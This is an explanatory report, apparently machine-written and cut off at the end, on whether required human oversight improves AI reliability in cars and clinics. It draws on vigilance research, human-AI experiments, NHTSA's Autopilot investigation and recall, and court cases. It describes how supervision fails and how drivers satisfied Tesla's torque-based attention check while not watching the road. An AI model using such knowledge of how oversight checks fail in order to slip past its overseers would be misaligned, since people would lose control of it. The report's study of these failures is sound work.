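# Do mandatory human-oversight requirements make high-risk AI in vehicles and medical diagnosis more reliable?

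## What an oversight requirement is and how a human check can fail

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's duty and power to monitor an AI system, judge its output, and overrule or stop it. A human-oversight requirement makes this a condition of using the system. In the simplest form, a person must watch the AI or sign off on its work. For example, a manufacturer may sell a car that steers itself on the highway as long as the driver keeps watching the road, and a hospital may run software that marks suspicious areas on a scan as long as a radiologist signs the report.

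Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, and United Nations car rules require drivers to pay attention. Such rules have several motives. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) point out that a person can step in when a system fails, and that having a person involved keeps someone accountable for the decision. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on the control of industrial plants, remarked that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. Accountability and public acceptance might justify a requirement even if the overseer never caught an error. Whether a requirement improves reliability is an empirical question. Researchers have often studied whether adding a person lowers the number of harmful errors, but they have hardly tested whether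 a legal duty to add one does so.

### Four roles for the overseer

The word "oversight" covers jobs that have rather little in common. It helps to sort them by what prompts the person to act.

| Role | In a car | In a clinic | What prompts the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant supervisor | The driver of a car with partial automation (Level 2), which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver must watch the road throughout | An anesthesiologist who stays beside the patient while software adjusts the flow of a sedative | Only the person's own observation |
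| Fallback on request | The driver of a car with conditional automation (Level 3), who may look away within set limits but must resume driving after a takeover request | A physician who takes over when an insulin-dosing program withholds its advice | A signal from the system |
| Reviewer of each output | A driver who confirms each lane change that the car proposes | A radiologist who reads every scan together with the AI's marks and signs the report | Each new output |
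| Remote helper | A worker in an operations center who advises a robotaxi that has stopped | A nurse in a monitoring center who follows patients on many wards by screen | A call or an alert from far away |

The insulin program in the table is a real system, UpDoc, which hospital physician Rajiva Gupta describes in Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared it in 2025 to give insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians set the targets and limits, and the software may withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help.

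A constant supervisor must notice a fault without a prompt, sometimes within a second or two. A driver who takes over on request gets a prompt but must work out what the traffic is doing before acting. Reviewers usually have more time, but nearly everything they check may be correct. A remote helper sees only what the cameras and data link deliver, and may be looking after several vehicles or patients at once.

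Whatever their role, overseers must meet certain conditions to be useful. Faas and colleagues use the four that Sterz and colleagues name. An overseer needs causal power, meaning the practical means to intervene; epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to recognize a risk and deal with it; self-control, which a tired or drunk overseer lacks; and fitting intentions, meaning essentially the desire to do the job properly. Oversight is meaningful when the person can detect the system's errors and correct them in time, and in practice does so. It is nominal when somebody holds the post but lacks the time, information, attention or authority to change the outcome.

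Oversight can exist in name only even when everyone acts in good faith. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had to oversee an AI that graded student tests. The researchers told participants that university regulations required a human check, then gave them 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops gathered participants' experiences but did not measure how many grading errors they caught, so they illustrate the time problem but don't show how large it is.

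### When a second check lowers the error rate

An overseer can change the joint error rate, which is the share of cases that end wrongly after both the AI and the overseer have acted. The AI's own accuracy stays the same, so a radiologist's signature does not make the software better at finding tumors.

Three quantities determine it. Let p be the AI's error rate. Let d be the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that the overseer detects and corrects. Let f be the false-override rate, the share of the AI's correct outputs that the overseer wrongly changes. The joint error rate E is then

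E = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

The first term is the AI errors that get past the overseer, and the second is the correct outputs that the overseer spoils. Without an overseer the error rate would be p, so oversight improves on the AI alone only if E is smaller than p. Writing out the first term gives p − pd + (1 − p)f < p, and subtracting p from both sides leaves

pd > (1 − p)f

The errors that the person removes must outnumber the errors that the person adds.

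The counts below are for 10,000 cases and a hypothetical overseer who catches half of the AI's errors (d = 0.5) and wrongly changes 2 percent of its correct outputs (f = 0.02).

| AI error rate p | AI errors | Errors the overseer corrects | Correct outputs the overseer spoils | Joint error rate E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 500 | 180 | 0.068 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 250 | 190 | 0.044 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 198 | 0.0248 |

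An overseer who performs equally well in both cases removes about a third of the errors when the AI errs in one case in ten, but more than doubles them when it errs in one case in a hundred. The break-even error rate is p = f/(d + f), here about 0.038. At p = 0.01, even an overseer who caught every AI error would increase the total, because 198 spoiled outputs exceed 100 corrected ones. With a catch rate of one half, the overseer would have to spoil fewer than about one correct output in 200 to reduce errors overall. An oversight requirement that made sense for a mediocre system can therefore become harmful as the system improves.

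One large limitation of the formula is that it treats all errors as equally harmful. A missed cancer can be fatal, while a needless follow-up examination costs money and causes a few days of anxiety. In the bottom row, the overseer removes 50 errors and adds 198, so oversight still reduces total harm if a removed error would have done more than about four times the harm of an added one. In a car, many false overrides are cases where the driver brakes or steers unnecessarily, usually without consequence.

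The values of d and f also depend on how often the AI errs and on what the person does between errors, so they are not fixed traits of a person. In the middle row, where p = 0.05, if the catch rate falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and f stays the same, the joint error rate rises to 0.054. That is higher than the AI's error rate alone, so the check has become harmful. If the overseer never intervenes, d and f are both zero and E equals p.

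Not all studies of oversight test this condition. Some compare the human-AI pair with the human alone, which measures what the AI adds. A hospital that finds its radiologists more accurate with AI than without it, for example, does not yet know whether their checks improve on the AI's own accuracy. The inequality above applies to the comparison between the pair and the AI alone, which measures what the human adds. A stricter design compares the pair with whichever of the two does better alone.

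Judging a legal duty would require comparing how well the human and the AI perform together before and after the duty came into force. This is hard to do well because the software changes over the same months, and many companies and hospitals would have kept a person in place anyway. A duty can also change the person's job, for instance by requiring more signatures without allowing more time.

### Why overseers miss errors

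The oldest evidence concerns people who watch a display on which little happens. At the request of the Royal Air Force, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had observers watch a clock-like device whose hand moved in single steps and report its occasional double steps. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University, reproduces results from three laboratories. In one, detections fell from about 85 to 75 percent; in the other two, they started at around 70 percent and ended slightly above 50. The signals in those experiments came about 30 times an hour, far more often than any driver should expect a car to fail.

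Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. This casts doubt on any rule that mainly tells the overseer to pay attention, although a driver who risks a crash has stronger motives than a laboratory volunteer.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. An observer may become worse at telling a signal from a non-signal, or may see as well as before but become more reluctant to report signals. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found reluctance in experiments in 1963 and 1965, while a 1963 study by Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a real loss of discrimination. Others suspected that observers spend stretches of time not looking. In the formula above, reluctance lowers both d and f, so the overseer misses more errors but also spoils fewer correct outputs,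 whereas lost discrimination lowers d without that compensation. According to *The vigilance decrement*, recent work has cast doubt on how much of the decline comes from lost discrimination.

Rarity itself also makes people miss a larger share of the targets they are looking for. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, which the same review describes, observers saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one disk was slightly larger. The researchers varied the share of rows with a larger disk between 2 and 36 percent. When larger disks were rarer, observers detected a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues later found the same drop in detection in visual search, in which a person looks for an object in a cluttered image. An overseer's targets are the AI's errors, so we should expect the overseer to catch a smaller share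 of them as the AI improves.

Most overseers also have other tasks, and they judge for themselves how far they can trust the machine. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine that has usually worked. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence, even when other available evidence points the other way. It produces errors of omission, as when a driver overlooks a hazard because the car gave no warning, and errors of commission, as when a physician abandons a correct diagnosis for the software's wrong one. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They found that automation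 bias also affects experts, novices and teams, and concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. If that holds for present-day systems, an oversight requirement that relies on a training course and a warning in the manual is unlikely to prevent automation bias.

People can also trust a machine too little. In a randomized study of 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays, an AI model outperformed 78 percent of them on a standard measure of diagnostic accuracy, but giving them its output did not improve their performance on average. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, whose team ran the study, attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning that the physicians gave the output less weight than it deserved. The conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes his talk. When the AI is correct but the radiologist makes the final decision, neglect raises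 the false-override rate.

One remedy for poor vigilance is an alarm, which Bainbridge recommended for any rare event that an operator must notice quickly. She added that "a proliferation of flashing red lights will confuse rather than help." Operators may also develop alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings after many false or unimportant ones. Bainbridge also argued that an operator will not notice when the alarm system itself fails if it has worked acceptably for a long time.

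Bainbridge's main argument is that once designers have automated everything they can, people are left with two tasks that are harder than the original job: monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Manual skill decays without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Yet operators take over when something is wrong with the process and they need more skill than usual. They also lack knowledge of what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A driver who answers a takeover request has only seconds to understand the situation.

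Bainbridge saw a further difficulty in checking decisions rather than watching for breakdowns. If a computer makes the decisions because human judgment is not good enough, the human monitor has no sound basis for choosing which ones to accept. She called the monitor's job "an impossible task" and thought that, at best, the person can judge whether the decisions look acceptable in general.

Several of her remedies apply to the design of oversight requirements. Processes that can fail within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault hides the fault until it is out of control. Operators need regular practice, by hand or in a simulator, and the most successful systems may need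 the greatest investment in training because their operators rarely intervene.

Bainbridge drew on process plants and flight decks of the 1970s and early 1980s, and she argued mostly from the structure of the job, using few measurements of accidents. The loss of skill should be less of a problem for a radiologist who still reads every scan than for a driver who has let the car steer for a year. Her point about takeovers applies almost directly to cars.

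### What experiments with human-AI pairs have found

The mechanisms explain how a check can fail, but not how often it does. The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported results for humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

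The human-AI pairs did clearly better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger (−0.27) on tasks that required a choice among fixed options, as most diagnosis does. Explaining the AI's output or showing its confidence made no significant difference.

The effect of combining humans with AI depended largely on which performed better alone. When humans did, the pair outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI did, the pair performed worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the sample found both results, using the same interface and an AI accuracy of 73 percent in each task. People sorting bird photographs were 81 percent accurate alone and 90 percent accurate with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55 percent accurate alone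 and 69 percent accurate with the AI, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. In terms of the formula, the bird sorters removed more errors than they added and the review readers did the reverse, although d and f can't be calculated separately from accuracy figures alone.

This finding counts against oversight requirements in fields where AI has become more accurate than the people who check it, and parts of medicine may be approaching that point. Gupta cites a 2026 study in *Nature* in which an autonomous system called MIRA diagnosed 87.8 percent of 311 simulated cases correctly, against 78.1 percent for physicians. But in more than 95 percent of the systems in the meta-analysis, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results concern reviewers and are weak evidence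 about drivers who supervise a moving car. Many participants were also crowdworkers or students. Results varied widely between experiments, and findings about an AI that errs in a quarter of cases are a poor guide to how people would oversee one that errs in one case in a thousand.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, object that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They re-analyzed all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In the typical study, people had one session with a median of 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback. In those conditions, the human and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12). Without feedback they tended to do slightly worse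 (g = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also gave explanations (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

Berger and colleagues call their conclusion correlational because it comes from comparing studies, none of which varied feedback experimentally. It fits Mackworth's finding that feedback sustains attention. It also suggests that people can improve with experience more in some oversight roles than in others. A driver learns at once that the car has braked for nothing, while a radiologist may wait months to find out whether a scan they cleared was clear.

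Liu and colleagues carried out a meta-analysis of 52 empirical studies of human-AI teams in medicine. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, it found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. It also found that clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in sequence with it, one handing over to the other. A rule that requires only a signature at the end therefore permits the less effective, sequential arrangement.

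Gupta gives figures from an unnamed analysis of 52 studies, very probably Liu and colleagues'. Clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both partners working separately, and some did worse. The size of the gain deserves some caution because the figure comes from a newspaper column. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of human-AI teaming, also cites a healthcare analysis in which AI often helped clinicians but strong complementarity was rare. That analysis is probably Liu and colleagues' too, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

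*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines clinicians who work with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians using the AI did not always outperform it. Documentation quality improved, but factual error rates remained at roughly 26 to 36 percent. The paper describes the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

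Most of this research measures performance on a task, but patients care about what happens to them afterwards. Gupta mentions a 2026 trial in Kenya in which AI improved diagnoses without significantly reducing treatment failure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, found that most of the studies reported benefits for human-AI teams but usually relied on short-term measures of task performance. The studies often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely tested either.

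## Tesla's driver-assistance systems and the recall meant to keep drivers attentive

Cars with partial automation require ordinary drivers to watch a machine that rarely fails, a task that vigilance researchers had studied in the laboratory. Tesla's Autopilot is a well-documented example. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes that initial reports had linked to the system. In December 2023, after discussions with the agency, Tesla recalled about two million cars to make drivers pay more attention.

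### What Autopilot controls and how the car checks for attention

Autopilot runs two features together. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, while Autosteer keeps the car in its lane by following the lane markings. Tesla designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, which have ramps and no cross traffic, but drivers can also switch it on elsewhere. In the recall report that accompanies NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla calls the driver the operator of the vehicle and says the driver must keep hands on the wheel at all times, watch the road, and steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it.

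Before the recall, Tesla's cars checked attention mainly by measuring torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. A sensor detects the slight resistance of a hand as the wheel turns. If it detects none for a while, the car shows a message, then sounds chimes, and finally switches Autosteer off. The sensor doesn't track the driver's eyes, so a driver can pass the test with one hand on the wheel while looking at a phone. Ford's BlueCruise, by contrast, uses a camera to follow the driver's gaze.

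NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) shows that drivers can have their hands on the wheel without paying attention to the road. It covers 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. Where video existed, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact. In all eleven crashes with more detailed data, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel, yet no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Most of these drivers met the car's own test of engagement, as nine of the eleven cars gave no alert about driver engagement until the last minute before impact, and four of those gave none at all during the final stretch of Autopilot use.

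In a broader set of 43 crashes with detailed logs, 37 drivers had their hands on the wheel in the last second. That is weaker evidence, since some may have grabbed the wheel only when they saw the danger. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate cars, had already criticized Tesla's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" in 2020 after a fatal 2018 crash, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. agency upgrades Tesla Autopilot safety probe, step before possible recall* (2022).

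Slight force on the steering wheel counted as a sign of attention, but stronger force switched Autosteer off and left the cruise control running. A driver could therefore turn Autosteer off without noticing, while the car kept its speed and still seemed to be driving itself.

### The 956 crashes in investigation EA22002

The investigation began in August 2021 with 11 crashes at emergency scenes. In June 2022 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA22002, and widened it to include how Autopilot affects the driver's supervision. By the time NHTSA closed the case in April 2024, it had sorted the 956 crashes as follows.

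| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The Tesla left its lane or the road after the driver inadvertently switched off Autosteer | 111 | 0 |
| The Tesla left the road in low traction, for example on a wet surface | 145 | 0 |
| **Analyzed** | **467** | **13** |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
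| Too little data | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully on, or the crash was unrelated | 81 | 7 |
| The car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| **Set aside** | **489** | **16** |

The evidence behind these counts is uneven. Investigators used onboard video, event recorders and data logs for 446 crashes up to August 2022. For the other 510, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some.

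Frontal crashes give the most direct evidence of whether drivers were watching. In 109 of them, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible. It was visible for at least ten seconds in 19 cases, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in eight. In the shortest cases, even an attentive driver might only have made the crash less severe. NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), describes all 211 frontal crashes as ones in which an attentive driver had enough time to avoid or mitigate the collision. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

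In the second group, drivers had accidentally overridden Autopilot's steering. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* examines 55 of these crashes, and in 43 the car crashed less than five seconds after the override. In the low-traction crashes, the car usually left its lane almost as soon as it lost grip, so watching the road would have given the driver little time to act. Oversight had failed earlier, when the driver chose to use Autopilot on a wet road against Tesla's recommendations.

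NHTSA concluded that foreseeable misuse by the driver played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes. The word "foreseeable" matters legally because, by the agency's reasoning, driver misuse does not rule out a defect in the car, particularly when the design makes the misuse predictable. NHTSA judged that Tesla had combined weak checks on the driver with a system that encouraged drivers to trust it, and called the company an industry outlier. When a driver nudged the wheel, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. The competing systems that NHTSA tested paused lane centering and resumed it automatically, which let the driver stay involved in steering. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" suggested that the car did not need its driver.

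### What the crash counts cannot show

The counts do not measure how often drivers failed as supervisors, because the sample includes only drivers who crashed. A driver who noticed a stopped fire engine and braked in time would not appear in it. Without those cases, the share of Autopilot's errors that drivers caught cannot be calculated. The 211 frontal crashes would imply about 21,100 errors if drivers had caught 99 percent of them, but only 422 if they had caught half.

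There is also no crash rate per mile. Tesla learns of a crash automatically only if the car has a cellular connection and the antenna survives. The data it receives is mostly from crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive-driven safety device, and NHTSA notes that only 18 percent of police-reported crashes set off an airbag. Most other manufacturers hear of fewer crashes than Tesla because they wait for customers to file claims, so comparing crash counts would not have helped. The agency compared Tesla with its competitors partly by examining the circumstances of crashes and testing the cars.

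The investigation also had no comparison group of similar people driving manually on the same roads. Drivers in ordinary cars look at their phones too, and some hit parked vehicles as a result. EA22002 therefore can't show whether Autopilot supervised by a driver was safer or more dangerous than manual driving. It does provide good evidence that drivers could satisfy the car's attention check and still miss a hazard in plain view.

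### The recall as a test of stricter oversight

Tesla filed recall 23V838 on December 12, 2023. It covered 2,031,220 cars and consisted of an over-the-air software update. Tesla said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation. Drivers' duty to supervise did not change, but the software was to enforce it more strictly from a known date. This is fairly close to the before-and-after comparison one would want for judging an oversight requirement.

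NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

- Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. In this mode an accidental override also cancelled the cruise control, so the car slowed noticeably and the driver could tell that the steering was off.
- Away from highways, the car applied stricter attention checks as it approached traffic lights and other traffic controls.
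- The car monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on.
- A driver who forced the system to shut off three or five times, depending on whether the car had a usable cabin camera, lost Autopilot for a week.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, the warning text became larger and moved higher on the center screen.

Only the suspension gave drivers a lasting reason to change their habits. Larger text only urges drivers to pay attention, and urging did not help the observers in Mackworth's vigilance experiments. The single-pull mode addressed a real source of confusion, but it was off by default on cars already on the road, so drivers had to find it in a menu. NHTSA's testers found they could change the setting while driving.

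NHTSA opened recall query RQ24009 on April 25, 2024, the day it closed EA22002, to examine whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal collisions, six happened in low-traction conditions, and five followed an inadvertent override. None of the crashes had caused a reported injury.

The crash counts from before and after the update are not comparable without the miles the cars drove on Autopilot. The agency counted 216 crashes of the same three types in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month, and 20 in the later four and a half months, or fewer than five a month. But the later count was preliminary and covered only cars with the update, whose number grew as Tesla rolled it out. The 20 crashes do show that the update did not eliminate any of the three types.

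NHTSA also tested cars directly, and with the cabin camera covered, its testers could not identify a difference in when the sequence of driver warnings began before and after the update. The finding is preliminary and does not show whether warnings came earlier when the camera had a clear view. But drivers who cover the camera are the kind the recall was meant to reach. Philip Koopman, who studies automated-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, drew a harsher conclusion from the agency's letter. He said in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that it showed the recall had done little to solve Autopilot's problems.

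NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update, which would have allowed a better comparison using crash rates. Those rates would still have needed careful interpretation, because Tesla had also released other updates to reduce skidding on wet roads and high-speed collisions in turn-only lanes. Fewer crashes might therefore have reflected a better AI rather than more attentive drivers.

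Tesla's first reply, in July 2024, is not public because the company requested confidential treatment for all of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). The recall query appears to have remained open in late 2026, with no published conclusion on whether the stricter checks reduced crashes.

### Full Self-Driving and warnings that come too late

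Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Tesla's more capable system. It changes lanes and responds to traffic signals, including on city streets, but the driver has the same duty to supervise it. It is now the subject of two federal investigations.

The first, which NHTSA opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations and covers about 2.9 million cars. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a repost of the news agency's report from that week, cites 58 reports of violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injured people. Some of the cars had run red lights or changed lanes into oncoming traffic. In six reported crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection on red and hit another vehicle. In each case the driver did not correct the AI's error in time, but the figures again leave out the errors that drivers did correct.

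The second investigation concerns poor visibility, such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes. In March 2026, with nine crashes under review, one of them fatal, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. FSD relies on cameras, and its software is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for them. NHTSA (2026) is assessing whether the software does this and alerts the driver in time to respond. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the agency found that FSD had given no alert until just before impact, and in several cases had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla told the agency that a software update would have affected about a third of the nine crashes, but NHTSA found failures both before and after updates. It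 asked Tesla for more information in July 2026.

Such late alerts are of little use. A Tesla approaching a stopped truck at 65 miles per hour covers about 29 meters per second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 44 meters before the brakes come on, and hard braking at 7 meters per second squared takes another 60 meters. To stop in time, the driver must begin to respond about 3.6 seconds before the car would reach the truck. If the alert comes one second before impact, the car hits the truck before the driver has started to brake.

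An attentive driver may see the truck without any alert, but cannot tell whether the software has detected it. Even with working cameras, the car would drive toward the truck for a while before braking, so at first the driver could not distinguish a car about to brake from one that had detected nothing. Waiting to find out may use up the time needed to stop. Braking early at every such hazard is safe, but most of those interventions will be false overrides, and the driver will gain little from the automation. An alert when the cameras first degrade would warn the driver to stop relying on the car before any hazard appears. Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail in obvious ways applies here, because without such an alert even a conscientious supervisor takes silence as a sign that all is well.

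Other drivers may not be supervising at all. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports that in September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the US Transportation Secretary to act on the misuse of both systems. He cited 43 videos, collected by NBC News, of people who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas. In October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of a California freeway and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active. If the driver's account is correct, the car's attention monitoring failed to detect that he was asleep.

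### Tesla's position and its safety figures

Tesla maintains that both systems require a "fully attentive" driver with hands on the wheel, and that the driver is responsible for intervening. In some crashes the driver clearly did cause the harm, including by overriding the system. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board found a driver in Texas had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator before his car struck a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. But the drivers in the EA22002 crashes had been told to stay attentive, and the instruction did not prevent those crashes.

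The company also publishes safety figures for driving with and without Autopilot. NHTSA describes them as typically giving the miles driven for each deployment of an airbag or similar device, such as a seat-belt tensioner. This leaves out most ordinary crashes, so comparing the figures with a national rate for all police-reported crashes is misleading. Only 18 percent of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment, so cars with an average record would seem more than five times as safe as the national average.

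Comparing Teslas on Autopilot with Teslas under manual control avoids that problem, but it still mixes different types of road. In a hypothetical example, cars crash once every 4 million miles on highways and once every million miles on other roads, whether the system is on or off. If 90 percent of the miles with the system on are on highways, it will average one crash per 3.1 million miles. If 40 percent of the manual miles are on highways, manual driving will average one per 1.4 million. The system would look more than twice as safe even though it had no effect on safety. A fair comparison has to match the type of road, and preferably also the weather, the driver and the age of the car.

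Researchers must also decide which crashes to attribute to the system. In the collisions at emergency scenes, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact on average, so counting only crashes with the system on at impact would miss many of them. NHTSA's information request for the recall query included any crash in which Autopilot was on during the preceding 30 seconds.

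Tesla's figures for supervised driving include no cars that ran the same software without a human supervisor, so even a perfectly matched comparison of this kind would not show what the supervisor adds.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In 2025, a jury in Miami considered how to divide responsibility for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla. On April 25, 2019, George McGee drove his Model S, which had Autopilot, through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour while bending down to look for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV and two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

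In August 2025 the jurors found Tesla 33 percent responsible and left most of the blame with McGee, who had failed in his duty to watch the road. Their reasoning resembles NHTSA's view that a driver's misuse and a defect in the car can coexist. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla was to pay about $243 million, made up of $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million in compensation to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. The jury's division of legal fault does not show how many crashes a better check on attention would have prevented.

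In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the trial evidence more than supported it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Washington Legal Foundation argued that Tesla's customer was primarily responsible and that the company had done nothing to deserve punishment (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had enough evidence to conclude that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November, Tesla again asked the court to vacate the verdict and blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

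## Crash and insurance records of supervised automation

NHTSA's Tesla investigation did not determine whether cars with partial automation crash more or less often than similar cars without it. Nissan and BMW sold the same models with and without partial automation, so two US research organizations funded by auto insurers were able to compare them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) used police crash reports, and its sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), used insurance claims.

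Like Tesla's own safety figures, their comparisons can't show what the driver's supervision adds to the automation.

### The Nissan and BMW studies

HLDI's 2021 studies, summarized in IIHS (2024), covered Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017. Like Autopilot, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and BMW's Driving Assistant Plus combine lane centering with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts to traffic. Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when a frontal collision is imminent, had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Adding ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction. On the BMWs, collision warning and AEB were associated with a 13 percent reduction, or 25 percent in cars that also had adaptive cruise control, but Driving Assistant Plus brought no statistically significant further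 reduction.

Insurance claims do not record the type of road, and many come from low-speed collisions in places where few drivers would use partial automation. A benefit on highways might therefore not show up in the totals. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked for such a benefit in police-reported crashes of the same models in 17 states. She counted only crashes in which the study car rear-ended another vehicle or unintentionally left its lane. She estimated mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and gender.

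The table compares cars with partial automation to cars with only the matching crash-avoidance feature, either AEB or lane departure prevention, which steers briefly when the car drifts out of its lane. A rate ratio of 0.74 means 26 percent fewer crashes per mile. The 95 percent confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Cars and crash type | Limited-access highways | Other roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
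|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, rear-end | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan Rogue, lane departure | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW and Mini, lane departure | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

Cicchino left out rear-end crashes for BMW because cars with Driving Assistant Plus also had more capable automatic emergency braking, so she could not have separated the effects of the two systems.

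### Fewer crashes where the feature is rarely on

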